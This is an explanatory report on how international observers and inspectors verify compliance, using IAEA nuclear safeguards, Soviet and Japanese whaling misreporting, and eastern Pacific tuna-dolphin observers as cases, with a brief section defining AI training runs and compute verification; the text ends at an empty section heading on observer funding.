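# International observers and inspectors: how states check compliance with resource and technology agreements, and what checking AI training runs would take

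## What observers and inspectors do, and where state consent enters

International agreements on weapons, fisheries and dangerous technologies often let outsiders visit and check that the parties comply. Most of this work is routine. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, flies in the evening before, leaves the hotel at six, drives three hours to a power station and waits for an escort. *A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) gives the timetable of an average visit. The inspector spends a quarter of an hour with the operator and the national authority, then up to an hour checking the plant's records of fuel bought, stored and used. A radiation scan and putting on protective clothing take another hour before anyone enters the reactor hall. Inside, the inspector examines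 the seals on the reactor and the IAEA's own cameras, then leans out over a pond sixteen metres deep to look for the blue glow that spent fuel gives off.

*A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector*, by Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei, describes how one inspector identifies fuel assemblies through a camera while a colleague checks them against the plant's figures. The team may ask the operator to move an assembly for a better look. It may also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to a laboratory in Austria to be tested for traces of nuclear material. The inspectors meet with the plant's staff again before leaving. Almost every step requires the host to act. The government lets the team into the country, the plant provides an escort, and its staff move the fuel when asked.

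### Why states want more than a promise

A state that gives up a weapon or limits its fishing stands to lose if other states cheat. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three purposes for checking compliance: to detect breaches, to deter them, and to let states that keep the rules show that they do. Because of the third purpose, a compliant state can benefit from admitting inspectors when its neighbours suspect it of cheating.

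Imperfect detection can still deter cheating. A government considering it cannot know whether or when other states will notice, and hiding a violation costs money. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written for the US Congress in 2011, adds that a cheating state may have to build new facilities or alter old ones, and may end up with less confidence in the weapons it has hidden.

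Officials have disagreed about how good detection has to be. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant breach in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective" verification, which would also detect militarily insignificant breaches, because it considered tolerating them politically damaging. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two standards were much alike in practice when officials defended a treaty before the Senate.

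A more serious objection is that states may not respond to the cheating they detect. Many American analysts of the Cold War held that the United States would lack either the means or the will to respond to Soviet cheating even if it saw it, so close monitoring could not make such treaties worth having. UNIDIR accepts part of this objection, conceding that checking cannot replace enforcement and does little to restrain a state that does not mind getting caught. Checking can give the other parties early warning, but this is useful only if they are prepared to act on it.

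### Observers and inspectors

An observer is someone a state or an organisation places at an activity to record and report what happens, usually without the power to stop it. An inspector has a treaty right to enter a site, examine it and check what its operator has declared. The inspected state is the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, the inspection takes place.

UNIDIR distinguishes observers from inspectors by how active they are. Observers mostly watch, with binoculars at best, while inspection is more intrusive and "may even be inquisitorial". The distinction is less clear on fishing boats. Model licence wording from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives a fishery observer reasonable accommodation and access to every part of the vessel, its records and its catch, which is wider access than many inspectors get. The two roles differ more in the work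 than in the access. An observer lives on board for the trip and records what the crew does, while an inspector comes for a few hours or days to check figures that someone else supplied.

Observers and inspectors can both keep records and enter the places their mandate covers. Inspectors can usually also take samples and question staff, within limits set by the treaty. Neither normally gives orders, so the IAEA team has to ask for a fuel assembly to be moved. Arrests are left to the police or coastguard of the state with jurisdiction, though an observer's notes can be used in court. FAO expects observers to record violations and, if necessary, give evidence later.

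How much observers and inspectors can see depends on coverage, the share of trips, sites or activities at which one of them is present. Governments, fishing companies and, in regional schemes, flag states or the fisheries organisation may all pay for it. FAO notes a growing reliance on industry funding, although the fisheries in the worst condition need observers most and are often the least able to afford them. It also wants the law to state that only the fisheries authority may appoint observers. Otherwise, a ship's owner could meet the requirement by naming a member of the crew.

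### Who sends the inspectors

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, sort inspectors by where they come from. Most often the parties inspect each other, as Americans and Soviets did at each other's missile factories. These inspectors work for a government with a direct stake in the result. Other treaties create their own inspecting body. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors belong to its secretariat, or permanent staff. States can also borrow inspectors from an existing organisation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the job of checking compliance to the IAEA, founded eleven years earlier.

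Whether states inspect each other directly or use a shared body depends largely on how many states are involved. Two governments can arrange visits to each other with little formal organization, but a hundred governments all inspecting one another would be very hard to coordinate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. A shared body also helps countries that have no satellites or laboratories of their own, and its members usually split the cost roughly according to the size of their economies.

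A treaty body may not have inspectors ready to deploy. Some keep a full-time corps with common training and equipment. Others, UNIDIR notes, rely on a list of people nominated by member states, who are called together at short notice without joint training and may not all be available.

### Declarations, visits and satellites

Checking normally starts from a declaration, which is a state's or operator's own account of its sites, materials or activities. Inspectors then test that account. For example, if a plant reports a certain number of fuel assemblies, they can count them. A visit to a declared site can show that the declaration about that site is accurate, but it may reveal nothing about a site that the state left out.

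A routine inspection takes place at a declared site under an agreed schedule or quota, and does not imply suspicion. Because the host knows roughly what to expect and can prepare, some treaties add short-notice or random visits, which also imply no suspicion but leave the host less time to hide things.

A challenge inspection is an inspection of any site, declared or not, that one state demands because it suspects another of a breach. The definition in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose text the OPCW publishes, covers any facility or location on a member's territory or in any other place under its control. Treaties with many members usually let a treaty body vote before the team sets out. Under a "green light" rule, the inspection goes ahead only if the body votes for it. Under a "red light" rule, it goes ahead unless the body votes to stop it, so the accused state needs enough supporters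 to block it.

Because challenge inspections need approval and meet hostility, UNIDIR expects them to start later than ordinary short-notice inspections, even though speed is supposed to be the point of a challenge. A state might also abuse the process by demanding an inspection to embarrass a rival or to look for secrets unrelated to the treaty. Some treaties make the accuser pay for an unjustified request.

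Routine visits can also expose secrets. A chemical company does not want strangers to learn its production methods, and an air force does not want them to see the aircraft parked beside the ones they came to count. The usual answer is managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected state shield secrets while inspectors still check compliance. The host may drape a cloth over a piece of equipment, switch off certain computers, or open only some areas of the site, which the inspectors may pick at random. If the object the host most wants to hide is also the one that would show whether the state is complying, both sides have to find other evidence.

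States can also check each other from outside using national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence. The United States and Russia have drawn most of their information about each other's nuclear forces from these sources and, as the Congressional Research Service observes, would use them even without a treaty. On-site inspections operate only under a treaty. Treaties can also help satellites see more. Several American-Soviet agreements forbade interference with the other side's satellites, and the START treaties obliged each side, on request, to open the roofs of its missile silos so that satellites could count what was inside. International bodies are warier of using national intelligence, since they may lose their reputation for impartiality if they depend on one or two countries for information.

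### Why an inspector needs permission

Under international law, no state may exercise public power on another state's territory without its permission. A foreign official can visit as a tourist, but sealing a door, demanding to see the accounts or taking samples from a tank on behalf of another government or a treaty body is an official act, and doing so without the host's consent violates its sovereignty. States use treaties to give this consent in advance and set its limits. They normally also grant inspectors diplomatic privileges, which protect them from harassment while they work.

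The UN Security Council can order inspections without a treaty, because its decisions can bind a state that objects. UNIDIR counted two inspection bodies that the council had set up this way by 2003, both for Iraq.

The high seas belong to no state, so consent there comes from the flag state, which registers the ship and whose law applies on board. Apart from a few exceptions, such as piracy, other states may not board the ship there without the flag state's agreement. FAO's sample text for a regional fisheries treaty therefore lets one member put observers on another member's vessels only "with the consent of that Party". A coastal state has more bargaining power in its own waters, because it decides who may fish there and can make carrying an observer a condition of the licence for both foreign and domestic boats.

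### The separate moments of consent

In practice, a state consents in several steps rather than once by signing, and it can agree to one step but refuse the next.

A state consents most visibly when it joins a treaty. A government signs the Chemical Weapons Convention and then ratifies it through its own constitutional procedure, or accedes later if it missed the signing. It must accept every article, because the convention permits no reservations to them. A state that does not join has no obligations to the inspectors.

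States also have a say over individual inspectors through designation, in which a treaty body or another party proposes named inspectors and the state accepts or refuses them. Some treaties let a state refuse all inspectors of a given nationality. Treaties limit the right to refuse because a hostile government could otherwise reject everyone proposed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must accept enough inspectors for the secretariat to rotate them, and once notified of an inspection, it may no longer try to remove anyone from that team.

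After a state accepts inspectors, they still need its cooperation to enter for each inspection. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the notice of an inspection states its purpose and type, the site, the time and means of arrival, the names of the team and the equipment it will bring. Every team enters through Delhi, and India then has to take it to the site. The inspectors' aircraft also needs a permit. Under New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, each side had to issue standing clearance numbers for the other's inspection flights, which removed one possible excuse for delay. A reluctant host has many others, and can stall over procedure and legal details for a long time before it actually refuses entry.

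Some checks need the host state's continuing permission. The IAEA's cameras keep recording after its inspectors leave, and its seals stay on containers until inspectors return to examine them. Under the American-Soviet treaties, inspectors lived at missile factories and watched the gates for years. A host can allow every visit it agreed to and still disconnect a camera or refuse entry to the technician who would repair it. The resulting gap in the record is hard to fill, because returning inspectors can count what is there now but can't observe what happened in the meantime.

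Finally, a state can leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", with 90 days' notice to the other members and the Security Council. The notice must state the extraordinary events that the state believes have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that wants to avoid the political consequences of leaving might stay in and refuse to cooperate, which is a breach. The other members can then suspend its rights under the convention, recommend collective measures against it or take the matter to the Security Council, but none of these steps by itself gets inspectors into a factory.

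### Training runs, AI chips and FLOP

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers through a training run, a computation that passes data through the model repeatedly and corrects the numbers slightly each time. A run often lasts months and uses many thousands of AI chips, which are processors that do enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication, and the size of a run is measured by its total number of FLOP. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) at 40 per cent of that speed, perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because the most advanced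 models need so much of it and because large clusters of chips are physical objects that outsiders can detect and measure. Locating the chips does not show what they are used for, since the same chips can do many kinds of work. Chip-use verification means checking what owners use their declared AI chips for.

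## Whaling: the observer exchange of 1972 and the false catch records

Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in December 1946. Under the treaty, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set catch limits and seasons, protected some species outright and fixed a minimum length for others. Much of the whaling took place far from land. A fleet consisted of a factory ship, which processed the carcasses, and small catcher boats, sometimes more than twenty, that killed the whales. Only the people on board could see what the fleet caught.

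The commission left each flag state to watch its own ships. Under the *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946*, the rulebook attached to the treaty, every factory ship had to carry at least two inspectors so that one could always be on duty. The government with jurisdiction over the ship appointed and paid them. The whalers reported the number, species, sex and length of the whales they killed, and nobody from outside checked the figures.

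### What the Soviet inspectors did

Soviet inspectors recorded many violations in reports that stayed secret until after the Cold War. *Too Much Is Never Enough*, by the whale biologists Ivashchenko and Clapham, quotes several of these reports. In 1966 the inspectors on the factory ship *Dalniy Vostok* noted that the fleet had caught 4,391 of its 6,006 whales (73 per cent) illegally. They explained that the fleet could not have met its state production target with legal whales alone. Crews that met their target earned a bonus of 25 to 60 per cent of salary, and the ministry often set the next year's target at the level they had just reached.

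Two years later the inspectors on the same ship tried to enforce the rules and forbade hunting undersized sperm whales. Moscow suggested by telegram that they work with the captains to meet the target unconditionally. Later two more telegrams arrived together, one in which a senior fisheries official called the illegal catches unacceptable and another with a request for 12,000 tons of raw product on top of the plan. The inspectors gave the captains strict warnings, the captains began avoiding nursing females, and for three days the fleet caught nothing. The ministry then sent further instructions, and inspectors and managers agreed to do whatever the target required. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell write in *Soviet Illegal Whaling* that national inspectors generally helped fulfil the plan and ignored illegal catches, with occasional exceptions.

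### The corrected catch

Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, revealed the illegal whaling in a speech to marine mammal scientists in Texas in 1993. Former Soviet biologists, some of whom had kept the real data at personal risk, then helped correct the record. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets and shore stations killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them to the commission.

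Most of the unreported whales came from the Antarctic, where the Soviet fleets killed 338,336 whales and reported about 185,800. They killed 48,721 humpbacks there and reported 2,710. They also killed 3,368 southern right whales, which had been protected since 1935, and reported 4. Two fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks in the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand then had to close because too few whales were left. Soviet whalers took more Antarctic humpbacks between 1949 and 1972 than all other fleets combined (Walsh 1999, *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972*).

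The false reports also led the commission to make a bad decision. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported many of them as males. Other members concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so the commission lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage whalers to take smaller females instead. The Soviet fleets had in fact already depleted the females.

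### How the Soviet Union held up an observer scheme

Norway proposed international observers in 1954. A secret report on the Soviet Union's 1961–62 Antarctic season estimated that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed there were taken in violation of the rules, and that the fleets would lose all of that catch if international inspection began.

Soviet delegates rarely opposed the idea of observers openly, but instead named something else that had to be settled first. When Norway and the Netherlands left the convention in a dispute over quotas, the Soviet Union declined to discuss observers until every whaling country was equally bound. It then wanted to wait until five governments had ratified a quota agreement signed in 1962. At one point its commissioner said that observers on Soviet ships should come only from communist countries.

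The five Antarctic whaling nations signed an observer agreement in October 1963, but the Soviet Union then refused to apply it without a new division of the quotas. Japan, which had spent heavily on foreign fleets to obtain their quotas, was reluctant to reopen the question. The agreement expired after the 1965–66 season without coming into operation. Talks on a new scheme continued until the commission accepted one in 1971, seventeen years after Norway's proposal.

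The other members had little power to compel a government to cooperate. Any government could exempt itself from a commission decision by objecting within 90 days. The commission also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, since members reported only their own. Many people suspected the Soviet fleets of cheating. A committee of scientists found the Soviet catch data so erratic that it left most of the data out of its analysis, and a Soviet captain advised one committee member, Sidney Holt, not to waste too much time on the figures. Norwegian whalers discussed Soviet cheating among themselves in 1960, but nobody raised it formally at the commission for fear that the Soviet Union would walk out.

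During the delay, Soviet fleets killed far more whales than their quota allowed. The commission counted Antarctic catches in blue whale units, in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. In 1971–72, the last season before observers arrived, the three Soviet fleets in the Antarctic had a quota of under 1,000 units and took 2,133.7. They also killed 11,221 sperm whales, which the unit did not cover.

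### How the observers worked

The whaling nations had been prepared, on paper, to accept an observer with every Antarctic fleet under the unused *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships* of 1963. Governments would nominate the observers and the commission would appoint them, with each country supplying at least as many observers as it had fleets. The observer would live on the factory ship with the rank and accommodation of a senior officer. He could examine the catch records, check the species, size, sex and number of whales, and use the radio for uncoded messages, but he had no authority to interfere with the whaling.

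At the end of the season the observer would show his report to the ship's master or manager and to the senior national inspector, who could attach comments before it went to the commission's secretariat. If he found a serious violation, he was to inform the secretariat at once. The commission would pay him £750 a season and recover the expense from the governments with fleets at sea, half in proportion to their quotas and half to their number of fleets. His own government could pay him more if it wished.

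The commission also appointed the observers under the International Observer Scheme that began in 1972, but the governments that nominated them paid them. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell reconstruct the scheme's first season in the North Pacific from the commission's papers in *New data on Soviet blue whale catches in the eastern North Pacific*. Japan and the Soviet Union exchanged observers. From June to September, two Japanese observers, Imazeki and Mizuno, were on the Soviet ships *Dalniy Vostok* and *Vladivostok* respectively, while Soviet observers sailed on all three Japanese factory ships. Imazeki normally worked as a government supervisor on Japan's Antarctic factory ships, and Mizuno was an officer on one. Both had instructions to report serious violations to the commission immediately.

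A later *Agreement Between The United States Of America And Japan*, signed in May 1975, applied the scheme to whaling stations on land. Its terms closely resembled those of 1963, except that the nominating government paid all of its observers' costs, including salary, travel, lodging and cables. Observers were to take instructions only from the commission.

### Sperm whale lengths before and after 1972

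Once the true Soviet records became available, researchers could use them to test Japan's figures. Two fleets hunting the same species in the same waters should find roughly the same proportion of large animals. In *What's the catch?*, Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015) compared the lengths of female sperm whales from the North Pacific in the secret Soviet reports with those Japan had sent to the commission. They counted the females of at least 11.6 metres, the legal minimum until 1972. They chose 1968 and 1969 to represent the years before the observers and 1973 and 1974 for the years after, because reliable Soviet lengths did not exist for the years in between.

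Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) repeated the comparison for the Southern Hemisphere in *Stretching the truth*. They had individual records from 1960 to 1975 that a Soviet biologist had preserved from one Soviet fleet, the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*. The Japanese figures ran to 1979.

| Waters and years | Females in Japanese reports | Share at least 11.6 m | Females in true Soviet records | Share at least 11.6 m |
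|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Pacific, 1968–69 | 1,568 | 97.3% | 12,578 | 6.6% |
| North Pacific, 1973–74 | 821 | 11.7% | 4,366 | 2.7% |
| Southern Hemisphere, 1960–71 | 5,799 | 98.1% | 5,536 | 2.8% |
| Southern Hemisphere, from 1972 | 1,665 | 9.1% | 4,153 | 4.1% |

Because the two countries' whaling effort differed, Ivashchenko and Clapham also divided each North Pacific catch by the number of days that catcher boats had worked. Per boat per day, the Japanese fleets had supposedly caught 7.6 times as many legal-sized females as the Soviet fleets in 1968, and 9.1 times as many in 1969.

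The closest comparison comes from 14 days in August 1969, when two Japanese fleets worked an area of the eastern North Pacific that three Soviet fleets had already hunted. The Japanese fleets reported 461 females, 454 of them of legal size. The Soviet ship *Slava*, in the same area then, killed 250 females, 8 of them of legal size. The Soviet fleets found only 381 females of legal size in the whole North Pacific that year. Japan also reported 141 females of 12.5 metres or more in 1969. The Soviet fleets caught nearly six times as many females overall as Japan did, and found two longer than 12.5 metres.

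Innocent explanations for the difference between the Soviet and Japanese records are weak. Japanese gunners might have been choosier, but Soviet crews also wanted big whales, which helped them meet their production targets. The fleets might have hunted in different places, but in the Southern Hemisphere both countries took almost all their females north of 50° south, and in August 1969 they were in the same patch of ocean. Whalers throughout the industry occasionally "stretched" a whale they had misjudged in the water, adding a little to its recorded length to avoid a penalty, but that can't account for nearly an entire catch.

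The most damaging evidence is in Japan's own figures and is independent of the Soviet data. Of the 5,799 females that Japan reported from the Southern Hemisphere before 1972, 5,133 (88.5 per cent) had lengths between 11.6 and 12.0 metres. No whale population has that many of its females within the same half metre, and the range is unlikely to start exactly at the legal minimum by coincidence. Japan also reported 99.6 per cent of males as legal, which is just as odd because the family groups in warmer waters include many small young males.

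### What the comparison leaves open

Japanese figures changed abruptly after 1971. In the Southern Hemisphere, the share of females above the old limit fell from 98 per cent to 20 per cent in 1972 and 7.5 per cent in 1973. The share of males above it fell to less than two thirds. Clapham and Ivashchenko had predicted such a drop, reasoning that observers made cheating harder.

However, as Clapham and Ivashchenko mention in a footnote, the minimum length was also lowered to 9.2 metres in 1972. A crew that had been recording ten-metre whales as 11.6 metres no longer had a reason to, whether or not a Soviet observer was on deck. The drop therefore strengthens the case that the earlier lengths were false, but it does not show how much of the improvement was due to the observers.

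The Soviet catch is better evidence on that point. Soviet crews had ignored the old limit, so relaxing it gave them little reason to change what they killed. Yet females under 11.1 metres fell from 92 per cent of the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*'s female catch before 1972 to 80 per cent afterwards. Clapham and Ivashchenko think the observers probably prevented the crew from taking many whales below the new minimum. In the North Pacific, the Soviet lengths for 1973 and 1974 in the commission's database match those in the internal reports, which suggests that false reporting of lengths had stopped there, at least in those years. Evidence from one fleet and two seasons can't establish much, but it points to a real effect.

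The studies also leave the true Japanese catch unknown. They show that the reported lengths were false, but not what the real lengths were or whether the fleets also misreported how many whales they killed. Toshio Kasuya, a Japanese whale biologist, told Ivashchenko and Clapham that biologists on the factory ships were not allowed to measure the whales. Another biologist's account of the practice would help. Japan has released no internal fleet records like the Soviet ones. It is also unclear how crews reconciled the invented lengths with their oil production, since small whales yield less oil. Even after 1972, Japan reported a higher share of large females than the Soviet records contain, and nobody has explained why.

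### Illegal catches with observers aboard

In July, August and September 1972, during the first North Pacific season under the scheme, the *Dalniy Vostok* and *Vladivostok* fleets killed 17 blue whales off the coasts of Washington and Oregon. The commission had banned killing blue whales in the North Pacific from 1966. Ivashchenko and colleagues found the catches in a joint scientific report by the two fleets, which does not record which ship took which whale. The fleets killed five of the whales on 22 August, including one 24 metres long.

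Both Japanese observers were on board throughout. Imazeki reported six undersized whales and Mizuno two, all of them fin or sei whales, and the commission's summary for the season recorded no serious infractions. The observers may have missed the blue whales, since each ship had only one observer, who could not be on deck 24 hours a day. But they noticed fin whales that were only slightly too short, which makes it less likely that they overlooked blue whales, the largest of all animals.

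Other evidence points more directly to collusion. In a 2009 paper, Mikhalev, Savusin and Bushuev told the commission that illegal catches and false reporting had continued well after 1972 with the complicity of the international observers. *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, a response by Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues, drew attention to how the observers were selected. They came only from countries that had made a bilateral deal, and those countries had an interest in the whaling they were watching. The Soviet Union was selling whale meat to the Japanese at sea during the same period. A Japanese observer who reported a Soviet violation could have reduced Japan's supply of meat and prompted Soviet observers to look harder at Japanese ships. In *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), a memoir by the Soviet whale scientist Berzin, the editors put "monitoring" in quotation marks when describing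 the arrangement.

The two sides in whaling shared an interest in ignoring violations, but other countries that inspect each other may not. American and Soviet missile inspectors, for example, worked for military rivals that had good reason to report a breach.

American observers at Japan's land stations faced obstruction. Michael Tillman, who supervised them from 1976 to 1986, described it in a statement quoted by Ivashchenko and Clapham. The hosts sent his two observers, both biologists fluent in Japanese, to the wrong station, hundreds of miles away, or lied about when the catch would come in. By his account, they were lucky to see half of the landings in any season, although the 1975 agreement entitled them to observe freely.

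### Talks on a replacement

The commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Members then negotiated over a Revised Management Scheme, the set of controls and inspections that would apply if commercial whaling resumed. Each side blamed the other for the lack of progress, and supporters of whaling argued that existing oversight was adequate. Clapham and others replied in 2007 that Japan and Norway kept DNA records of legally killed whales but would not let outsiders check them against the meat on sale.

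Experts also disagreed about how much the Soviet case still mattered. Holt told *Science* that the Soviet data showed the need for a watertight international system. Lars Walløe, a whale scientist at the University of Oslo, thought that the incentive to deceive had weakened because whalers now sold meat instead of oil. But the genetic surveys of markets in Japan and Korea that Ivashchenko and Clapham cite repeatedly found meat from illegally taken species, which is hard to reconcile with Walløe's argument.

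In 2010, after years of talks on the IWC's future, its chair and vice-chair tried to break the deadlock with the *Proposed Consensus Decision to Improve the Conservation of Whales*. Four years later, Ivashchenko and Clapham judged that whaling inspection was essentially the same as it had been forty years before.

The North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO), a smaller regional body, started an observer scheme for hunting in 1998. Under the rules in NAMMCO (2021), observers may have no financial interest in the hunt they watch, and their pay must demonstrate that independence. NAMMCO's *Proposal for Increased Remuneration of Observers* (2021) records that observers originally received 1,200 Norwegian kroner a day, with travel, meals and lodging covered. By the time NAMMCO was planning its 2008 season, this was too little to attract observers from every member country. Some candidates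 earned more in their ordinary jobs and would have lost money unless they did the work during their holidays.

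## Tuna fleets: observers on every large ship, and on few of the others

In the eastern Pacific, large yellowfin tuna often swim underneath herds of dolphins, so fishing crews look for dolphins to find the tuna. Speedboats drive the dolphins together while the ship lays a purse seine around them, a wall of netting often more than a kilometre long. The crew closes the bottom of the net by hauling in a cable. Before bringing the tuna aboard, the crew reverses the ship so that the far edge of the net dips below the surface and the dolphins can escape over it. Dolphins that get tangled or trapped in a fold of the net drown.

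The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which manages tuna fishing in the region, estimates that crews killed roughly 130,000 dolphins this way in 1986. In June 1992 the fishing states agreed in La Jolla, California, to limit the deaths. They later turned the agreement into a binding treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), which entered into force in February 1999. The treaty has its own members and budget, but the IATTC's staff serve as its secretariat.

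Its central rule, according to IATTC's *AIDCP Budget* (2026), is that large purse seiners must carry an observer on every fishing trip. "Large" means able to hold more than 363 tonnes of fish.

### A limit for every ship

A ship that wants to set its nets around dolphins needs a dolphin mortality limit, which is the number of dolphins it may kill in a year. A ship that reaches its limit must stop setting nets around dolphins until the next year, though it may still catch tuna in other ways. Flag states apply for limits for their ships. According to IATTC's *Meeting Report* (2025), the members granted 107 limits for 2025 and received 103 applications for 2026, 47 of them from Mexico.

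The average limit in 2025 was 45.79 dolphins per ship, or 4,900 for all 107 ships. Actual deaths were far lower: IATTC's *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DML) for 2025 and 2026* counts 942 dolphins killed in 11,175 sets (casts of the net), or about one for every twelve sets. The rate was about the same in the part of 2026 that the review covers, with 585 deaths in 7,082 sets.

If the whole fleet shared a single limit on dolphin deaths, one careless crew could use up everyone else's allowance, and crews would gain little from being careful. Individual limits avoid this, but they work only if somebody counts the dead dolphins on each ship. Sampling a third of the trips would give a decent estimate for the fleet, but it would not show whether a particular captain had exceeded his limit.

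### From the deck to the review panel

An observer's trip begins at one of the tuna commission's field offices, in ports such as Manta in Ecuador and Mazatlán in Mexico. IATTC's *AIDCP Budget* (2025) lists the staff's duties. They ask the company when the ship will sail, choose and brief an observer, and get him on board. They stay in touch during the voyage. When the ship returns, they debrief the observer, check and correct his forms, and enter the data.

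A large purse seiner can't legally fish without an observer, which gives the programme some power over the ship before it sails. AIDCP's *Amendments To The Agreement On The International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2003) forbid assigning an observer to a ship with a dolphin limit unless its captain is on a list of qualified captains. The treaty's original fee rules, which AIDCP's *Amendments to Annex II (12), and Annex VIII.2.c* (2009) reproduce, also denied an observer to any ship that had not paid its fees.

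At sea, the observer counts the dolphins that die in each set and notes whether the crew followed the rules and had the required equipment, such as a floodlight strong enough to see the net after dark. He can't order the captain to release the dolphins or abandon a set.

The observer's notes can still cost the ship a good deal of money. Each dolphin death counts towards the limit, and tuna from a set that killed a dolphin can't carry the treaty's own "dolphin safe" certificate. The crew therefore has a reason to care what he writes, and he lives with them for weeks.

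If the record suggests a violation, the secretariat takes the case to the International Review Panel, on which governments sit with representatives of the tuna industry and environmental groups. The panel decides whether the case looks like an infraction and sends it to the government responsible for the ship. Only that government, normally the flag state, can investigate and impose penalties, such as a fine or the loss of a licence.

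IATTC's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2025) record that in August 2025 the panel reviewed two alleged violations and referred both to the governments concerned. In October it referred what the members called an extraordinary case of high dolphin mortality, which the observer had not properly reported. Neither meeting's minutes mention a penalty. The panel's agenda does include a standing item for reviewing what governments have done about the infractions it reported, according to IATTC's *Report of the Meeting* (2025). A government that does nothing will have to explain itself to the others, but those governments can't try the case themselves.

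The United States has complained that cases fail for lack of evidence. In October 2025 it proposed that observers testify at hearings when needed. Supporters argued that without the observer's testimony a government would probably lose its case even if a violation had taken place, and that observers had been doing compliance work for years. Opponents wanted to keep the job mainly scientific, as it was at the start. They also feared that a shipowner's lawyers would accuse observers of making false statements, and thought the pay was too low to justify that risk. The proposal failed because the members decide by consensus.

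The worry about legal trouble had a real basis. Two months earlier, the panel had discussed an observer who was in detention and had asked for a group of experts to advise on what to do when police or prosecutors investigate events on a ship with an observer aboard.

### What brought the deaths down

Recorded dolphin deaths fell by more than 99 per cent between 1986 and 2025 because crews got much better at letting dolphins out of their nets. They still set nets around dolphins more than 11,000 times in 2025.

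It is harder to say how much of the decline the observers caused. The commission estimates that dolphin deaths had already fallen to about 15,500 in 1992, the year before ships received individual limits. By then, crews had better nets and more practice at releasing dolphins. The largest American canneries had announced in 1990 that they would stop buying tuna caught by setting on dolphins, and the United States had restricted imports from countries whose fleets killed too many.

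The U.S. *International Dolphin Conservation Program Act* kept up the commercial pressure after the treaty. It makes it national policy that the American market should not reward purse seiners that fish in the eastern tropical Pacific outside the programme. Access to American customers therefore gave fleets a reason to accept observers even if they did not care about dolphins.

Dolphin deaths fell from about 15,500 in 1992 to under 4,000 in 1993, the first year of individual limits, when practically every large ship carried an observer. This drop is the best evidence that the limits and the observers worked. Market pressure probably contributed too, but it had begun two or three years earlier, so it does not explain the timing well.

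The figures also depend on observers reporting every death they see, since leaving one out makes the programme's record look better. The unreported case of 2025 shows that this can happen, although one case in a year of about a thousand trips doesn't suggest that it is common. Even honest observers may miss some deaths. A calf separated from its mother during the chase can die later, out of sight, and scientists working with the commission are studying how often such separations occur.

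Low dolphin deaths in the nets do not show that the herds have recovered. In October 2025 the members put $810,800 towards a project to estimate the herds' size by finding close relatives among sampled animals. Two sampled dolphins are more likely to be close relatives if the population is small.

### Two employers for the same job

At least half of the observers' trips have to come under the tuna commission's own international programme. A government may run a national programme for the rest, and seven members do. Ecuador's national programme covers a third of its fleet's trips, and the other six normally cover half. The commission covers every trip for members without a programme of their own. IATTC gives these numbers of trips for 2025, including some on which the ship did no fishing in the eastern Pacific:

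| Flag | National observer | Commission observer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 158 | 314 | 472 |
| Mexico | 123 | 117 | 240 |
| Panama | 62 | 67 | 129 |
| Venezuela | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| Colombia | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| United States | none | 33 | 33 |
| European Union | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| El Salvador | none | 25 | 25 |
| Nicaragua | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Guatemala | none | 4 | 4 |
| All | 419 | 631 | 1,050 |

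A national observer works for a programme in the country whose fleet he is watching, as the Soviet inspectors on whaling ships did. But on tuna ships a commission observer does the next trip, or the one after, so the commission's staff could see in the data if national observers regularly reported fewer dolphin deaths than commission observers on the same ships. Soviet whaling had no comparable second set of records until after 1972. In the toothfish fisheries of the Southern Ocean, states go further and take observers from a country other than the flag state.

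The split is not always even. In 2025 Mexico, Venezuela and Colombia each had slightly more national than commission observers. Venezuela said that in some countries observers have great difficulty getting permission to join or leave a ship, or can't finish the paperwork before it sails, so whoever is available takes the trip. It proposed that governments commit to easing the procedures in their ports and that the commission give observers a common accreditation. The members accepted only the accreditation. They had first discussed the problem in 2021, according to IATTC's *Note from the Chairperson* (2026).

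### Who pays for the observers

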